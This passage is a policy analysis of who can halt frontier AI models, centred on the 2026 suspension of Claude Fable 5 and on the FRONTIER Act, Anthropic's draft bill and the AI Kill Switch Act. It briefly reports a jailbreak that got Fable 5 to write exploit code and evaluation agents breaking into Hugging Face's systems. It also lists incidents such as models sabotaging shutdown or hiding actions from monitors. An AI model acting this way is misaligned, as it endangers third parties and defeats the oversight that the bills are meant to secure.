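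The technical body would need staff and access to models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined what it would take to make an OpenAI proposal work. The proposal would write the state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. A body that has the power to set numbers but cannot test models itself will end up adopting the numbers that companies suggest.

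Revisable rules matter most for withdrawal, since much of the evidence appears only once a model is in use. OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model in the summer of 2026 because of failures that its existing tests had not captured, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Yet the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI only to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are not working. The framework sets no deadline for the review and no rule on whether the model stays in use meanwhile.

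A standard could require a developer to restrict the affected function within a day of confirming a safety failure, and to restore it only after the model passes a test based on that failure. Restricting one function would usually be better than switching off the whole model, because hospitals and businesses may depend on it. A developer can do neither once it has published the weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Releasing an open model therefore needs stronger evidence of safety than releasing a model that stays on the developer's servers.

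## Who can stop a training run or block a release

Congress has never passed a law that lets officials stop a training run or block a release because a model is dangerous. Yet in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks, using export rules that it normally applies to goods and technology.

### The available powers

Officials who learn of a dangerous model can act only if they have the legal power. The table lists the main powers from weakest to strongest.

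| Power | What officials can do | Laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Make the facts known and let customers, investors and other agencies react | The June 2026 US order; California's SB 53 |
| Fines | Penalise false reports, missing reports or broken policies | California, New York and Illinois |
| Court order | Ask a judge to halt a model | Anthropic's draft bill |
| Official order | Restrict or halt a model without going to court first | EU AI Act; FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act (US bills) |
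| Approval before release | Keep a model off the market until it passes a review | China's rules for public services; Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) |
| Approval before training | Prevent a run from starting | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) |

The June 2026 order rules out licensing, so officials who dislike a test result can only warn people about it. States can fine developers, but only for concealment and broken promises. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments dropped the ban.

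Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and any commitments the developer offers can be made binding. This power covers models on the EU market, so it does not extend to a training run in California.

China requires some services to be reviewed before release. Under Article 17 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt developers that offer nothing to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without this review. The assessment mostly covers content.

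US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update, it would set up a compulsory evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems above a compute threshold, and developers would have to comply before releasing such systems.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, would go furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has safety rules in place, according to Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency, MeriTalk reports. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty",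 according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet this definition.

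### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

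The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little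 to keep this particular ability from attackers, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

It is also unclear who in the government had assessed the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job, S&P Global reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the company's repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

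The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but had never used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. The rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. Export law also controls the "release" of technology, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or source code. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible, because an answer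 that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology. However, that argument supports blocking particular answers more than banning all foreign access. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Three days later, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with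 US interests, a standard that no developer could have checked its model against before release.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

Two federal proposals would replace this kind of improvisation with a set procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one of them with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

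The bill uses the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model's help with a weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model evading control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the disaster could be years away, which would give the Secretary wide discretion.

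Anthropic's draft uses the same amounts of harm but requires the risk to be near-term. According to Baker Botts, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework also listed AI-accelerated AI development as a catastrophic risk, but the draft does not include it among the grounds for halting a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model.

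Suppose that on 1 March an outside evaluator concludes that a model could black out a regional power grid, causing billions of dollars in damage, and that its safeguards would not prevent this. The developer already uses the model internally, plans to release it in April and disputes the finding. The table compares what would happen under each proposal.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
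|---|---|---|
| Who must the evaluator tell? | The Commerce Secretary, by 4 March | The Commerce Department, by 4 March |
| Who decides? | The Secretary | A federal judge |
| What evidence is needed? | A preliminary determination for a provisional order; a written finding with facts and reasons for a final one | Proof of a foreseeable, near-term risk above the harm limits and from a listed cause |
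| How soon could the model stop? | The day the Secretary serves an order | When the judge grants the request |
| What could stop? | Development, release and internal use | Release and use |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent, the Secretary could skip this step and explain why in writing. For example, if the Secretary serves a provisional order on 5 March, the company has until 15 March to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days from receiving the request to decide, so a request made on the last day must be decided by 14 April. The provisional order expires on 19 April at the latest, but the Secretary could replace it on 15 April with a final order lasting until 14 July. The Secretary could then renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time on the basis of new findings.

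The company could not ask a court to review the evidence until the final order. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer. In this example, the company would wait 41 days for an independent judge, more than twice as long as the Fable 5 controls lasted. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Anthropic's draft would involve a judge from the start, which protects the company better but leaves the model running until the judge acts. Federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within a day in urgent cases, so the delay can be short. Proof is a greater difficulty, because evidence that a model defeated a simulated network may not persuade a judge that it is about to cause $1 billion in damage. If the government has to wait for stronger evidence, the damage may occur before it gets an order.

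Only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers a training run. Its orders would also apply to modified versions of a suspended model and to later models trained substantially on that model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid an order by distilling the model into a smaller one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The duty to include a technical assessment with a finding would apply only once the Secretary had published relevant methods, so a Secretary could avoid it by publishing none. Requiring the department to publish its methods within a fixed time would prevent this.

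### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems or cut off particular users. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order them to do so after an incident. Qualifying incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

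This bill covers much smaller harms than the other two, but it applies only after an incident. A dangerous test result would not be enough, because the bill excludes behaviour in red-teaming and other structured tests. OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. Officials could have answered that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had broken into another company's systems. The bill also applies to companies that offer the technology to others, so a prototype that a company uses only internally might fall outside it.

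A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. For a consumer product such as Fable 5, the company could reach a court sooner this way than under the FRONTIER Act. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, which would help investigators but mean the weights could still be stolen.

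### The case for and against approval

Approval and disclosure regimes differ mainly in what happens when officials are unsure. A developer that needs approval must wait until officials are satisfied, but if it only has to disclose, the release goes ahead, as GPT-6 Astra's did, unless someone has both the power and the evidence to stop it.

Approval is most valuable for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. For a model on the developer's servers, an emergency power may be enough if officials learn of the danger in time. Requiring approval for every release is therefore hard to justify, but requiring it for the most capable open-weight models is easier to justify.

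Delays deprive people of useful models as well as leaving chips idle. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5, defenders who had been using it to find flaws lost access too. An approval system would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Firm deadlines for officials would limit the harm, but if a missed deadline counted as approval, the model that was hardest to assess could be released.

Opponents also fear that China would gain if only American developers had to wait. Blocking one model can achieve little when a foreign model offers the same ability, as the Kimi result shows. Rozenshtein adds that export controls on weights could bar foreign researchers from working at American companies, which rely on them. China's own review weakens the claim that any approval system must ruin a country's AI industry, though that review does not delay training. A narrow US power over exceptional models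 would probably hurt American developers little in this competition, but routinely requiring approval for every large run could hurt them much more.

Officials would also need to understand the models they judge. The central question in the Fable 5 dispute was whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything new, and industry and government had no common measure for this. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting one. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what users can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. An agency could adopt such a scale after testing it on past cases, since approval could otherwise depend on which expert an official consulted.

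### The fear of political misuse

An official with the power to halt a model could use it to punish a company. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates this risk. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued, arguing among other things that the label violated its freedom of speech, as Tech Policy Press reported. In late March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and referred in her ruling to retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Faegre Drinker called the ruling a preliminary victory. But Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) described the designation as still in force on 15 June, with Anthropic fighting it in court.

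Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the Fable 5 order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, according to Rozenshtein. However, Amazon's report gave officials a security reason to act, and they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. The evidence does not settle whether officials treated Anthropic unfairly, which is especially hard to judge without a published standard.

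Critics conclude that Congress should not give officials more power. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the episode a bad idea applied badly and argued that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The best reply is that officials can already halt a model, and their power to do so will have few limits unless Congress legislates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated its support for such a power while objecting to the order.

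Both bills contain such protections. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to send Congress each order within three days and to publish final orders, redacted if necessary. It would also bar the president and all other officials from using any other means to halt a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would similarly bar other agencies from suspending a model.

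The FRONTIER Act's protections have two weak points. First, an official might avoid the ban on other methods by citing a different reason, such as foreign military use, though a court could consider whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive. Second, before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law itself or to the Secretary's authority under it, so a company that thought a particular order was punishment for its public statements might have to wait to challenge it. Letting a judge review every provisional order within a few days would fix the second problem without preventing a fast response.

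### Federal override of state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still pass laws on children's safety, their own use of AI, and the conduct of companies that use AI systems without developing them. Anthropic's draft would override state laws in the same three areas.

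In exchange, the public would get the emergency power and several other things that no state can now provide. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring cases, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal administration.

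But states could no longer make up for a federal rule that proved too weak. The new under secretary for AI security could raise the act's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers reached dangerous capabilities with smaller training runs, California could not extend its own reporting rules to cover those runs.

The override could also leave a gap at the start, because it would take effect immediately while developers would have up to a year to publish the federal safety framework. During that year, a company might weaken its existing policy without breaking any enforceable rule. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

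The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have barred states from legislating on how AI systems are built, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but concluded that its sweeping override of state law made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects, so this criticism applies less strongly to it.

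President Trump has also tried to restrain state laws without Congress. In an executive order, he told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law would override some of them. Faegre Drinker reported that neither agency met its deadline.

### Prospects after the elections

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

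The new Democratic majorities will probably press for rules on frontier models. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The newcomers include Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and wants independently verified safety standards, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, who would ban superintelligence. Lieu plans to push his shutdown bill.

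People who agree that a law is needed may still disagree on its terms. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill before disagreements with Anthropic put the effort on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). The president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A narrow emergency power with support from both parties has a better chance of becoming law than a ban or a general licensing system. But to sign the FRONTIER Act, President Trump would have to accept limits on the kind of improvised action his administration took against Fable 5.
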